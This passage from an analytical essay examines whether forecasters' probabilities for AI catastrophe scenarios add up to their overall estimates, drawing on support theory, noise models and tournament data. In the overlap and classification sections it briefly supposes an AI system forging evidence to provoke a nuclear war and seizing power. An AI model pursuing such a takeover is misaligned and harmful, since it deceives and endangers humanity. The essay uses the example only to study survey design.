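Suppose an interviewer asks for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe "by persuading people to stop having children, or in some other way". A forecaster who would otherwise have pictured a takeover may focus on this unusual example, find it implausible, and give a lower number. In the experiment with the pets, atypical examples cut the average by about a fifth. The same reduction would lower a 9% estimate to roughly 7%, though the proportion probably won't carry over exactly from pets to AI.

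When the far-fetched pathway gets its own question, the answer can't lower the total, because a probability can't be negative. But the forecaster may then underestimate the catch-all that follows. After three strange scenarios, "any other way" may bring more strange scenarios to mind, and the forecaster may forget that ordinary ones count too.

The variety of the examples also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked some participants about events such as an Italian businessman travelling to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Others saw "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Over four experiments with 1,115 people, participants gave higher probabilities overall when the lists were more varied. In a pilot with 86 of those people, the average for questions with no examples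 was between the averages for the two kinds of list. If this holds for AI, naming three versions of takeover should produce a lower estimate than naming takeover, misuse and war, even if both lists end with "or in some other way".

Redden and Frederick identified another way that extra detail can lower probability estimates. It makes a description harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. The effect was strongest when people already had the details in mind. AI specialists are therefore likely to show it, since they would learn nothing new from a list but would still have to read it.

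Listing an event's components within a single question does not reliably raise its judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted such an increase in three problems and observed it in only two. In one of those two, people judged a trial more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict", possibly because many forgot about hung juries when the question didn't mention them.

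Separate questions can also produce superadditive totals. Idson and colleagues report that Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found probabilities for two complementary hypotheses that summed to less than 100%. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, this happened with hypotheses that had little support. Support theory's basic formula rules out such totals. Idson and colleagues changed the formula to allow for people treating the hypothesis in the question differently from its rival, and the new version predicted judgments more accurately.

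At least one account allows for differences in both directions. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, use the mathematics of quantum theory without assuming that anything quantum happens in the brain. Ordinary probability treats "A" and "A with B, or A without B" as the same set of possibilities. Busemeyer and colleagues drop the assumption that people can always consider A and B within one common set, which lets the two descriptions receive different probabilities. The difference can go either way, so their approach covers both the homicide example and the atypical lists. That flexibility makes it less useful to anyone writing an AI survey, who would need to know in advance whether a particular list will raise or lower estimates.

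### Noise in the estimates

A more ordinary possibility is that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. Costello and Watts (2012) show in *Surprisingly Rational* why these errors might not cancel out over many answers.

In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by going through episodes in memory and counting those that contain it. Each time she checks an episode, she has a small chance d of misreading it, either counting an event that isn't there or missing one that is.

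Suppose 10 of 1,000 remembered episodes contain the event, and d, the chance of misreading any one episode, is 0.01. She will miss one of the 10 only about once in ten counts, but on average she will wrongly count 9.9 of the other 990. The error rate is the same for both kinds of episode, but when the event is rare there are far more chances to err upwards. Her estimate will average almost 2%, although the true share is 1%.

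If P is the probability she would give without errors, her average estimate is:

(1 − 2d)P + d

For a catastrophe with P = 10% and d = 0.01, the average estimate is 9.8% + 1% = 10.8%. If the catastrophe is split into five scenarios, each with an error-free probability of 2%, the average estimate for each is 1.96% + 1% = 2.96%, and the five add up to 14.8%. Each probability still shrinks by 2% of its value, but the person adds the extra 1% five times instead of once. In general, the estimates for n scenarios add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole, on average, which here is 4 percentage points.

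The formula also explains why two complementary answers add up to 100%. "No catastrophe" has an error-free probability of 90% and receives an average estimate of 89.2%, which makes 100% together with the 10.8% for catastrophe. Costello and Watts's model produces this result without assuming it, whereas support theory builds it into the formula for judged probability. They point out that the result also counts against Minerva-DM, an older memory model in which people count episodes that merely resemble the event. Such errors can only raise estimates, so two complementary answers should total more than 100%.

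The formula may apply even though nobody has memories of AI catastrophes to count. Costello and Watts use memory to motivate it, but they stress that noise could come from other sources.

Their main evidence comes from a calculation in which the errors should cancel. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Each of the four estimates contains an extra d, but these cancel because two of the estimates are added and two subtracted. In two experiments, people's individual answers were biased, yet this combination averaged very close to zero. Four unrelated rules of thumb would be unlikely to produce errors that cancel this closely.

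But the simple version of the model doesn't fit the heart-attack study. When the whole is certain, the estimates for four parts should total 1 + 2d, so a total of 164% requires d = 0.32. With that much noise, no average answer could be lower than 32%, yet the physicians gave 14% and 26% to two of the outcomes. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, 134%, d would be 0.17, which is still too high for an answer of 14%.

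The college-major experiment presents a different problem, because the four answers for one course totaled 218% on average. At d = 0.5, a person reads her memory no more accurately than a coin flip would and every answer averages 50%, so the average total of four answers can't exceed 200%.

The model might still hold if the amount of noise differed between events, a possibility Costello and Watts mention in connection with another prediction. But the gap would then no longer depend only on n and a single d.

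The model also predicts no change when a single question lists an event's parts. "Homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger" is the same event as "homicide", so the same noise applies to both. Something other than noise must explain why estimates drop when horses and cirrhosis are listed.

Noise still matters because it could mean that a forecaster's actual belief lies outside the range between her overall estimate and her scenario total. One forecaster gave 9% to catastrophe overall and a total of 15% to four scenarios. If noise explains the whole gap, d is 6 points divided by 3, or 2 points. Her error-free probability would then be about 7.3%, lower than either answer, and the 2% she gave to "any other way" would be entirely noise. These are predictions about averages, so one forecaster's answers could differ from them by chance.

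### Drift towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation in 2005, which they called partition dependence. When people face a list of options, they start by treating each as equally likely, then adjust for what they know. They usually adjust too little, so the number of options affects the answer.

Busemeyer and colleagues give an example in which people assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. People give a higher probability to "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" than to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday", though neither wording contains any information about the weather. The first wording suggests two equally likely options, Sunday or not Sunday, at 50% each. The second suggests seven, one for each day, at 14% each.

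The Stanford doctors' answers partly fit an even split across the options. They gave gastroenteritis 31% when it was one of three options and 16% when it was one of six, close to the equal shares of 33% and 17%. But they put 50% on "none of the above" in the short list, so they were not just dividing the total evenly. Support theory can also explain the drop in gastroenteritis's share, and we can't use these averages to decide between the two explanations.

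The fault tree result also fits this explanation. A mechanic who started from equal shares would give each of seven branches about 14%. If three branches were removed, he would start from 25% for each of the remaining four, including "all other problems". He would raise the catch-all by less than the combined share of the three missing branches, and he would also raise the other three branches, which should not have changed.

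One simple way to model the drift is as a weighted average of a person's belief and the equal share:

(1 − λ) × belief + λ × equal share

The weight λ measures how far her estimate drifts from her belief toward an equal share for each option. Suppose she believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance and λ is 0.02. A packed question offers two options, catastrophe or no catastrophe, so the equal share for catastrophe is 50% and her estimate is 9.8% + 1%, or 10.8%. If the survey instead lists five scenarios alongside "no catastrophe", the scenarios' combined equal share is five sixths and her estimates for them total 9.8% + 1.67%, or about 11.5%.

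The packed figure is 10.8%, as in the noise example, because drifting towards 50% has exactly the same effect on the average as random misreading, with λ equal to 2d. If the interviewer asks about each scenario separately, as a yes-or-no question, the equal share is 50% every time and the total is 14.8%, again as with noise. On this account, the size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the survey's layout. The same five scenarios produce a gap of 0.7 points if they are listed on one page and 4 points if each has its own page.

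### More scenarios and rarer events

In the heart-attack and Quebec studies, the parts together covered every possible outcome. Most people who estimate AI risk are splitting something they consider unlikely, and the accounts differ in what they predict for that case and for longer lists of parts. The table gives the additivity ratio that each would predict, using the invented values from the examples. For support theory, the 10% and 1% are packed estimates, because the theory doesn't assume an error-free belief behind the answers.

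| Account | 5 scenarios, 10% risk | 10 scenarios, 10% risk | 5 scenarios, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support theory, discount weight of 0.5 for five scenarios | about 2 | about 2 or more | about 2 |
| Noise, d = 0.01 | 1.37 | 1.83 | 3.02 |
| Equal shares in one list, λ = 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.34 |

Under the noise model, every additional scenario adds another d, however pointless the division. An interviewer could split takeover into takeovers that begin on a weekday and those that begin at a weekend, and the total would go up by a point. Support theory permits an increase there but doesn't require one, because the split may not bring to mind anything that people overlooked when they judged the packed description.

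When all the options are in one list, adding more scenarios soon stops increasing the effect of drift towards equal shares by much. With equal shares, five scenarios listed with one other option would get five sixths of the probability, and a hundred would get only slightly more. With λ = 0.02, the total can exceed the packed estimate by at most 1 percentage point.

In Ayton's football odds, the excess grew with the number of scores, which fits both the noise model and support theory. His horse-racing figures are harder for support theory to explain. The horses' implied probabilities had a higher total in larger fields, although the bookmaker listed every horse and so left nothing to unpack. Ayton notes that the 1994 version of support theory implies additive probabilities in that case. The noise model predicts the rise, since the probabilities for n horses should total 1 + (n − 2)d, but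 a bookmaker who charges a bigger margin on bigger fields would also produce it.

Support theory and the noise model differ more sharply in their predictions for rare events. With a constant discount weight, support theory predicts that the gap shrinks with the risk, so the ratio of the split total to the packed estimate should be about the same for a forecaster who says 1% as for one who says 10%. Under the noise model, the gap for five scenarios is 4 percentage points whether the risk is 10% or 1%. At 1%, the packed estimate averages 1.98% and the split total 5.98%. As the risk approaches zero, the ratio approaches the number of scenarios.

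Equal shares in a single list also produce higher ratios for rarer events, but the ratio can't reach 2 if λ stays the same. With four scenarios the limit is 1.6, so equal shares in a single list can't explain all of the forecaster's ratio of 1.67. Equal shares could explain all of it if she answered four separate questions, as she did on Tuesday.

Very low forecasts limit how much noise there can be, because the formula never gives an average estimate below d. If a forecaster's packed estimate averages 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, her d can't be above 0.0038. The sum of her estimates for five scenarios would then exceed her packed estimate by at most about 1.5 points. That would barely change an estimate of 20%, but it could raise hers from 0.38% to 1.9%.

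## Checking that the scenarios describe the same event without overlap

Support theory, noise and drift towards equal shares all explain why two figures that should match do not. Before using any of them to explain a gap, an analyst should check that the figures should match. The checks, in order, are whether the figures share the same outcome, deadline and conditions, whether the scenarios overlap, and whether the list of scenarios includes a catch-all.

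### The same outcome

An "AI catastrophe" might mean that everyone dies, that a large share of humanity dies, or that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that researchers worry at least as much about outcomes that are similarly bad but fall short of extinction. Some definitions include these outcomes by referring to lost value or lost potential, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship could count as a catastrophe even if humanity survived.

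The choice of outcome can change the estimates greatly. In the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives medians of 12% and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by the same date. An analyst who compared scenarios for catastrophe with a packed estimate for extinction would find additivity ratios of roughly 4 and 5.6, even if every forecaster was consistent.

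In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. By the end of the project, the median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%.

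Changing the outcome multiplies the concerned group's figure by 1.6 and the sceptics' figure by about 8. The noise model also predicts higher ratios for rarer events, so an analyst who missed the mismatch in outcomes could easily take the sceptics' higher ratio as evidence of noise.

Under this definition, an AI takeover isn't a catastrophe if enough people and enough of the economy survive it. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover. A survey that listed "AI takes over" as a scenario would count that probability toward catastrophe again.

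If the scenarios use a broader outcome than the packed question does, their sum will be too high. A narrower outcome will make the sum too low, and the forecaster will look superadditive. A broader outcome can never be less likely than a narrower one that it contains, and researchers can check whether estimates follow this rule without asking about any pathways. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of questions on the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, found a violation on Manifold, where users put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people at 56% and the chance of one killing at least 1,000 at 55%. Fewer than 15 people had traded on either question, so the error may be weak evidence of how careful forecasters think.

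### The same deadline and the same conditions

Longer deadlines also raise estimates, by different amounts for different people. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being. When the period was extended from 2100 to the next thousand years, the concerned group's median rose from 35% to 40% and the sceptics' from 7.6% to 30%. If a packed question ended in 2100 and the scenarios had no deadline, the sceptics could appear subadditive by a factor of four while the concerned group looked almost consistent.

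Conditions are easier to miss, especially when a number has been copied without its original question. A Metaculus question asks whether an AI failure will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. In June 2026 the forecast in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* was 25%, which is a share of all global catastrophes, not a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* calculated the chance of an AI catastrophe when the share was 40%. At that time, Metaculus users gave a 33% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period this century, so the chance of an AI catastrophe was 40% of 33%, or 13.2%. With a share of 25% and the same overall risk, it would be about 8%.

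When a list of scenario estimates adds up to about 100% and the packed estimate is far lower, the listed figures are probably shares of the overall risk. But other conditional estimates can produce the same total by accident. Metaculus users put the existential risk at 50% if the first general AI system arrives between 2025 and 2030, 29% if it arrives in the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060 and 8% for 2060 to 2100. The sum of 99% is not a meaningful probability, because each figure assumes a different arrival period. To combine the figures, an analyst has to weight each one by the probability that the system arrives in that period. If the four periods were equally likely and covered every possibility, the overall risk would be about 25%.

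A scenario's description may include conditions that the forecasting question leaves out. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines how harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks might combine into a catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to keep up with, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Many takeover scenarios assume the opposite. If a forecaster gives Bales's scenario an 8% chance under those assumptions, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they hold, she should list it at 4%.

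### How much overlap can explain

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to an AI takeover, 8% to a catastrophic war and 5% to catastrophic misuse. The sum is 23%. If the three are independent, so that one happening would make the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one is 100% minus the chance of avoiding all three:

P(at least one) = 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95) = 21.3%

The sum is 1.7 points higher because it counts some futures two or three times.

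Independence is a poor assumption here, though. Governments at war might hand weapons and supply lines to AI systems that later turn on them. Suppose the forecaster thinks three quarters of catastrophic wars would cause a takeover. Then 6 of the 8 percentage points for war are already included in the 10 for takeover, and the chance of at least one of the two is only 12%. If misuse is still independent of both, the chance of at least one of the three is 1 − (0.88 × 0.95), or 16.4%.

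| How the scenarios are related | Chance of at least one | Sum divided by that chance |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 23% | 1 |
| They are independent | 21.3% | 1.08 |
| Three quarters of wars cause a takeover, misuse is independent | 16.4% | 1.40 |
| Every war and every case of misuse causes a takeover | 10% | 2.30 |

All four rows are coherent, although the forecaster gives the same three answers in each. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that when any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, the disaster is at least as likely as each condition. Overlap therefore can't justify a packed estimate below the 10% in the last row.

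The table also shows that overlap explains very little of the gap unless the scenarios are closely connected. The forecaster with the packed estimate of 9% and the scenario total of 15% gave her three named scenarios 6%, 4% and 3%. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 12.5%, and the 2% catch-all would bring the total to 14.5%. Overlap would then account for half a point of her 6-point gap. To find out whether it explains more, the interviewer can ask her how likely a takeover would be if a catastrophic war happened, and do the same for the other pairs.

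Questions about extinction need extra care because extinction can happen only once. "How likely is it that a takeover causes extinction?" could mean that a takeover is what kills everyone, or that it would do so if nothing else did first. Answers under the first reading can be added up, but answers under the second overlap because the same future can count toward more than one risk. In the independent example, if each risk is spread evenly over the period, switching from the second reading to the first should lower each answer by about half a percentage point.

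### Deciding which scenario a case belongs to

A survey writer can add a rule that puts every case in exactly one category instead of measuring the overlap. Suppose that, to gain control, an AI system forges evidence that one nuclear power is about to attack another, and seizes power during the war that follows. The forecaster gives this kind of case 6%. She also gives 4% to takeovers without a war and 2% to wars without a takeover, so her total is 12%.

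One possible rule classifies each case by its first sufficient cause, the earliest event that was enough to bring about the catastrophe. If the AI system was already powerful enough to win without the war, the loss of control had settled the outcome before the war began, and the case counts as a takeover. If its plan depended on the war, the case counts as a war. Forecasters then have to estimate how often each would be true, which is difficult to do in a survey.

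Another rule classifies a catastrophe by its proximate cause. Lawyers distinguish this from factual causation, a distinction that Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, calls fundamental. The usual test for factual causation is whether the harm would have happened without the event. Proximate causation requires a link close enough for the law to assign responsibility, and the last event in the chain doesn't always qualify. Most survey respondents aren't lawyers, so it is safer to ask for "the last major event before the catastrophe", which in this case is the war.

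The third option is an exclusion clause, such as "war, not including wars that an AI system starts to gain power". According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the 2022 tournament used one in its question about extinction from non-anthropogenic causes, which excluded natural pathogens.

| Rule | Takeover | War | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so each category includes the shared cases | 10% | 8% | 18% |
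| First sufficient cause, if the AI could have won without the war | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Last major event | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Only the war item excludes the shared cases | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Both items exclude the shared cases | 4% | 2% | 6% |

The three rules in the middle give the correct total, but one of them gives war four times the probability that either of the others does, so a headline such as "experts see war as the main danger" could depend entirely on the choice of rule. The rule in the last row excludes too much, leaving the 6% for engineered wars in the catch-all, where few respondents would think to put it.

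Questions on forecasting sites differ in which AI disasters they count. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* describes one Manifold question that counts only damage "directly" caused by an AI's actions and excludes cases where an AI merely helps people develop weapons. Two Metaculus questions require a malfunction and exclude disasters that people ordered. Another Manifold question also counts misuse and the use of AI in conflict. The engineered war would probably meet all three standards if nobody had asked for it. If a general had ordered the AI system to provoke it, the war would fail the Metaculus standard but still meet the broadest one.

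Another Metaculus question counts only events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the year before. This test helps decide whether something is an AI catastrophe at all, but it can't assign the case to a category. Both the AI system's bid for power and the war pass the test, because without the bid there would have been no war, and without the war there might have been no takeover.

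### Catastrophes with several causes

The sum will be too low if the list has no catch-all, or if people read the catch-all too narrowly. They may, for example, leave out combinations of the named pathways. Bales argues that harms from AI could interact and together do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose a forecaster thinks that cyberattacks, disinformation and mass unemployment each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe alone, and that there is another 4% chance of a catastrophe that requires all three. If she reads each item as "this alone causes a catastrophe", her answers add up to 3%, against a packed estimate of 7%. Her estimates look superadditive even though she has made no mistake. The catch-all should read "any other way, including a combination of the above".

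Bales also notes that anyone attributing harm to interacting causes has to avoid double counting, and that how finely to divide the causes is a practical choice.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that some catastrophes have no single cause. The "decisive" hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity can't recover. The usual example is a takeover by a superintelligent system. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an equally permanent collapse.

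Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. By then AI has filled public debate with fabricated material, eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and made surveillance routine. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and already unstable markets crash. Riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or their governments, and their distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

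On a list of takeover, misuse, war and "any other way", this story could fit almost any item. The cyberattack looks like misuse, and the last major event is a war. Classifying the story by its first sufficient cause doesn't help, because a healthy society might have recovered from the cyberattack, and the earlier damage might never have led to collapse without the cyberattack. A survey meant to measure this risk needs a separate item for gradual collapse and a rule for whether to count the wars at the end of the collapse under that item.

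The comparison also depends on whether the packed question includes gradual collapse. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in total. A forecaster who shares Ord's view will leave gradual collapse out of her packed estimate. If the list includes it, her sum will be higher for a reason unrelated to support or noise.

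Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. A forecaster could reasonably give a global collapse a 10% chance and a permanent one 1%, so a survey question has to specify which of the two to estimate.

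Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will add up. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that governments should monitor these risks for warning signs. Even if that is right, it doesn't help a forecaster who has to give an estimate today.

### When people disagree about the categories

Some people would count a war fought with AI weapons as an AI catastrophe, and others would count it simply as a war. The title of Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke's chapter in *The Era of Global Risk* takes an intermediate position, describing military AI as a "contributor" to global catastrophic risk. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is an 8% chance of a catastrophic war involving AI weapons, and that half of these wars would have happened without AI. One counts all 8 percentage points as AI risk, and the other counts only the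 4 points from wars that would not have happened without AI. Their estimates of AI risk differ by 4 points even though they expect the same future.

The line between misuse and loss of control is no clearer. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) sets out the usual definitions. A bad outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it. Grace finds these concepts less helpful for specific scenarios, such as one in which AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't care about.

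Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change. Companies that cut corners to win a race don't want to destroy the world, so "misuse" is the wrong word. "Accident" doesn't fit either, because to Krueger it suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, and the companies know they are taking a risk.

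Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Rob Bensinger proposed classifying outcomes by whether the developers intended them. Under his rule, if someone tries to become a dictator but fails to control the AI, the outcome is an "accident", since the person's goal made no difference to what happened. The engineered war is therefore an accident even if a would-be dictator built the system that started it. A survey writer who asked instead whether anyone had meant to do harm would classify the same case as misuse.

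Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between intended and unintended behaviour but accepted that "accident" and "misuse" don't cover everything. In his example, generals on both sides of a war tell their AI systems to win, the systems obey, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Nobody lost control of the systems, and Byrnes didn't think either side had necessarily misused them. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended that outcome.

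Byrnes also asked how much of the argument was about the word "accident" and how much was about which catastrophes are likely. He suggested replacing the word with a phrase meaning that the people who ran the code hadn't wanted the result. Krueger still objected, partly because the phrase only covers cases where one piece of code is to blame, which excludes many possible risks. So even perfect definitions would leave at least some of the disagreement unresolved.

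People who divide the risk this differently can have the same packed estimate. Suppose two researchers both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, mostly because they expect companies to race ahead with systems the companies can't control. The first calls this an accident and answers 9% for accident, 1% for misuse and 0% for anything else. The second, who uses the words as Krueger does, answers 1%, 1% and 8%. Both sets of answers add up to 10%, so both are additive, but averaging them would produce a breakdown that neither researcher accepts.

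Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in real forecasts, this time with time periods as the categories. The two groups' totals for bad outcomes over a thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%, but they expected the danger at very different times:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

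(The sceptics' three medians add up to more than 30%, which can happen with medians even if every sceptic was consistent.) Definitions are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because both answered the same questions with the same dates.

The groups also disagreed about how AI might cause extinction by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues worded the options so that they wouldn't overlap. The concerned group's medians were 12% for AI causing extinction on purpose, 3% for AI causing it unintentionally and 0.5% for people misusing AI. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Misuse had by far the lowest median in the concerned group and the highest among the sceptics, though the sceptics' figures are so low that their order may not mean much.

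Forecasters can also agree on every scenario and disagree about the whole. Two of them might both answer 10% for takeover, 8% for war and 5% for misuse, yet give packed estimates of 21.3% and 16.4%, because only the second expects most wars to cause a takeover. This would be impossible if the scenarios were a true partition, so the analyst should first look for overlap that the survey failed to rule out.

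## Whether published estimates add up

No published study appears to have asked the same people for both a packed estimate of AI catastrophe and a complete set of scenario estimates for the same outcome, so nobody has measured an additivity ratio for AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the probability of an AI catastrophe from four component probabilities, but states that its authors know of no expert estimates for any of them.

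Several surveys come close, but their totals are easy to overinterpret. If somebody calculated a total from the parts instead of asking the forecasters for it, it will match the parts whatever the forecasters believe.

### Why medians do not add up

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. The survey split AI catastrophe into five scenarios and a catch-all, whereas most surveys treat AI as one risk among many. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave a probability for each option. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single system quickly takes over the world, many influence-seeking systems take over, or systems pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The other two were war and misuse.

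Respondents assumed that a catastrophe had occurred and gave each scenario's share of the probability, so their answers can't show whether a packed estimate would have been lower. They do show that adding up medians can give the wrong total. Each of the five named scenarios had a median between 10% and 12.5%, and the catch-all had a median of 20%, so the six medians total between 70% and 82.5%, though each person's shares should total 100%. Clarke and colleagues also reported that the median respondent's total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, while the three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most.

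This can happen even if every respondent is consistent. Suppose three people each give the misalignment scenarios a total of 50%, but disagree about which one is the main danger:

| | Single system | Many systems | Easily measured goals | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Second person | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Third person | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

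The medians for the three scenarios add up to 15%, although nobody's total is below 50%. The sum of the medians can also be too high. If the first person had answered 25%, 25% and 0%, the second 25%, 0% and 25%, and the third 0%, 25% and 25%, each total would still be 50%, but the medians would add up to 75%. Adding medians can therefore make consistent people look either superadditive or subadditive.

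Means don't have this problem, provided the same people answer every question:

mean(x + y) = mean(x) + mean(y)

In the table, each scenario has a mean of 16.7%, and the three means add up to 50%.

The real answers resembled the table more than the reverse case. In the 2020 survey, 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. When most people give a scenario a low number and a few give it a very high one, the medians for the parts tend to add up to less than the median for the whole. An analyst who sees that low total could wrongly conclude that forecasters are not subadditive, even if their individual estimates are.

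Clarke and colleagues also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the medians may not all come from the same people. The means for the six options were all between 15% and 25%, not far from the 16.7% that an even split would give. This could be because respondents drifted towards giving each option an equal share, or because the means average over people who strongly disagree.

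The 2023 follow-up by Rosenberg and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Participants gave both a packed estimate of existential catastrophe from AI and probabilities for three ways AI could cause extinction. The concerned group's medians for the three ways add up to 15.5%, against 20% for the packed question. The sceptics' medians add up to 0.06%, against 0.12%.

Both groups look superadditive, but the packed question also covered unrecoverable collapse, which should raise its answers. Given that mismatch and only 11 people in each group, the figures are compatible with subadditive, superadditive or perfectly consistent judgments.

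### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament split the risk to humanity by cause, so AI was one of the parts. It can still show whether forecasters' estimates for the parts add up to their estimate for the whole, because the organisers asked about the total risk in a separate question. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. "Catastrophe" here means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

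| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the medians | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Median for the total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |
| Sum divided by total | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Support theory predicts a ratio of at least 1 when the listed risks make up the whole total, but this list has no catch-all. A forecaster's total should also include conventional war, climate change, nanotechnology and risks nobody has thought of. Even a consistent forecaster's listed estimates would therefore sum to less than her total, though the table can't show how much less. A ratio below 1 wouldn't necessarily contradict support theory, even if these were one person's answers.

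The figures for pathogens also come from a different survey. The tournament's funders worried that discussing the topic could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left it out of the tournament and asked about it afterwards in a single round of questions. Forecasters could not discuss their answers with a team, and some did not reply.

Leaving out even a few people can change a median a lot. The median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters, but 0.225% among the 78 in Hadshar's comparison with the later survey. Both medians use the original forecasts, so the drop of about 40% came from leaving out ten people. This matters for the catastrophe sum because pathogens account for more than a fifth of it. Pathogens contribute little to the extinction sum, which would be less than half the total with or without them.

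Medians turn out to explain much of the gap for extinction. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed the individual forecasts of about 160 participants, both superforecasters and experts. He converted each forecast into a constant yearly risk from 2023 to 2100 and left out answers of exactly zero. His medians and means give very different impressions:

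| Yearly risk of extinction | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.00128% | 0.0208% |
| Natural causes, excluding pathogens | 0.00006% | 0.0084% |
| Sum of the three | 0.0142% | 0.149% |
| Total, asked separately | 0.0287% | 0.165% |
| Sum divided by total | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the same forecasts, the three causes account for half of the total risk if we use medians and nine tenths if we use means. Leaving out the zeros makes little difference. With them included, the ratio for the means is about 0.89.

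On the means, the listed causes leave 0.016 percentage points a year, or roughly 1.2% over the whole period, for pathogens and every cause the tournament didn't ask about. If the average forecaster would put more than 1.2% on those remaining causes, the forecasts are subadditive. Hadshar's summary gives only medians for pathogens, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

The means have a weakness too, because a few people can dominate them. The highest forecast for natural causes was 0.885% a year, equivalent to a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, and it accounts for about 70% of the mean for natural causes. The highest forecast for the total was equivalent to a 96% chance of extinction and accounts for about 16% of that mean. Converting to yearly rates makes this worse, because it increases the highest forecasts relative to the others. So a ratio of 0.90 is better evidence than 0.50,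 but a few unusual participants could have produced it.

Adding up each forecaster's own answers would avoid both problems. The tournament collected the data needed to do this for every cause except pathogens, but nobody appears to have published the result. The sample would still be unusual, because these forecasters spent months on the questions and some of them probably checked their own arithmetic, which people filling in an ordinary survey rarely do.

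### Lists from earlier surveys and individual forecasters

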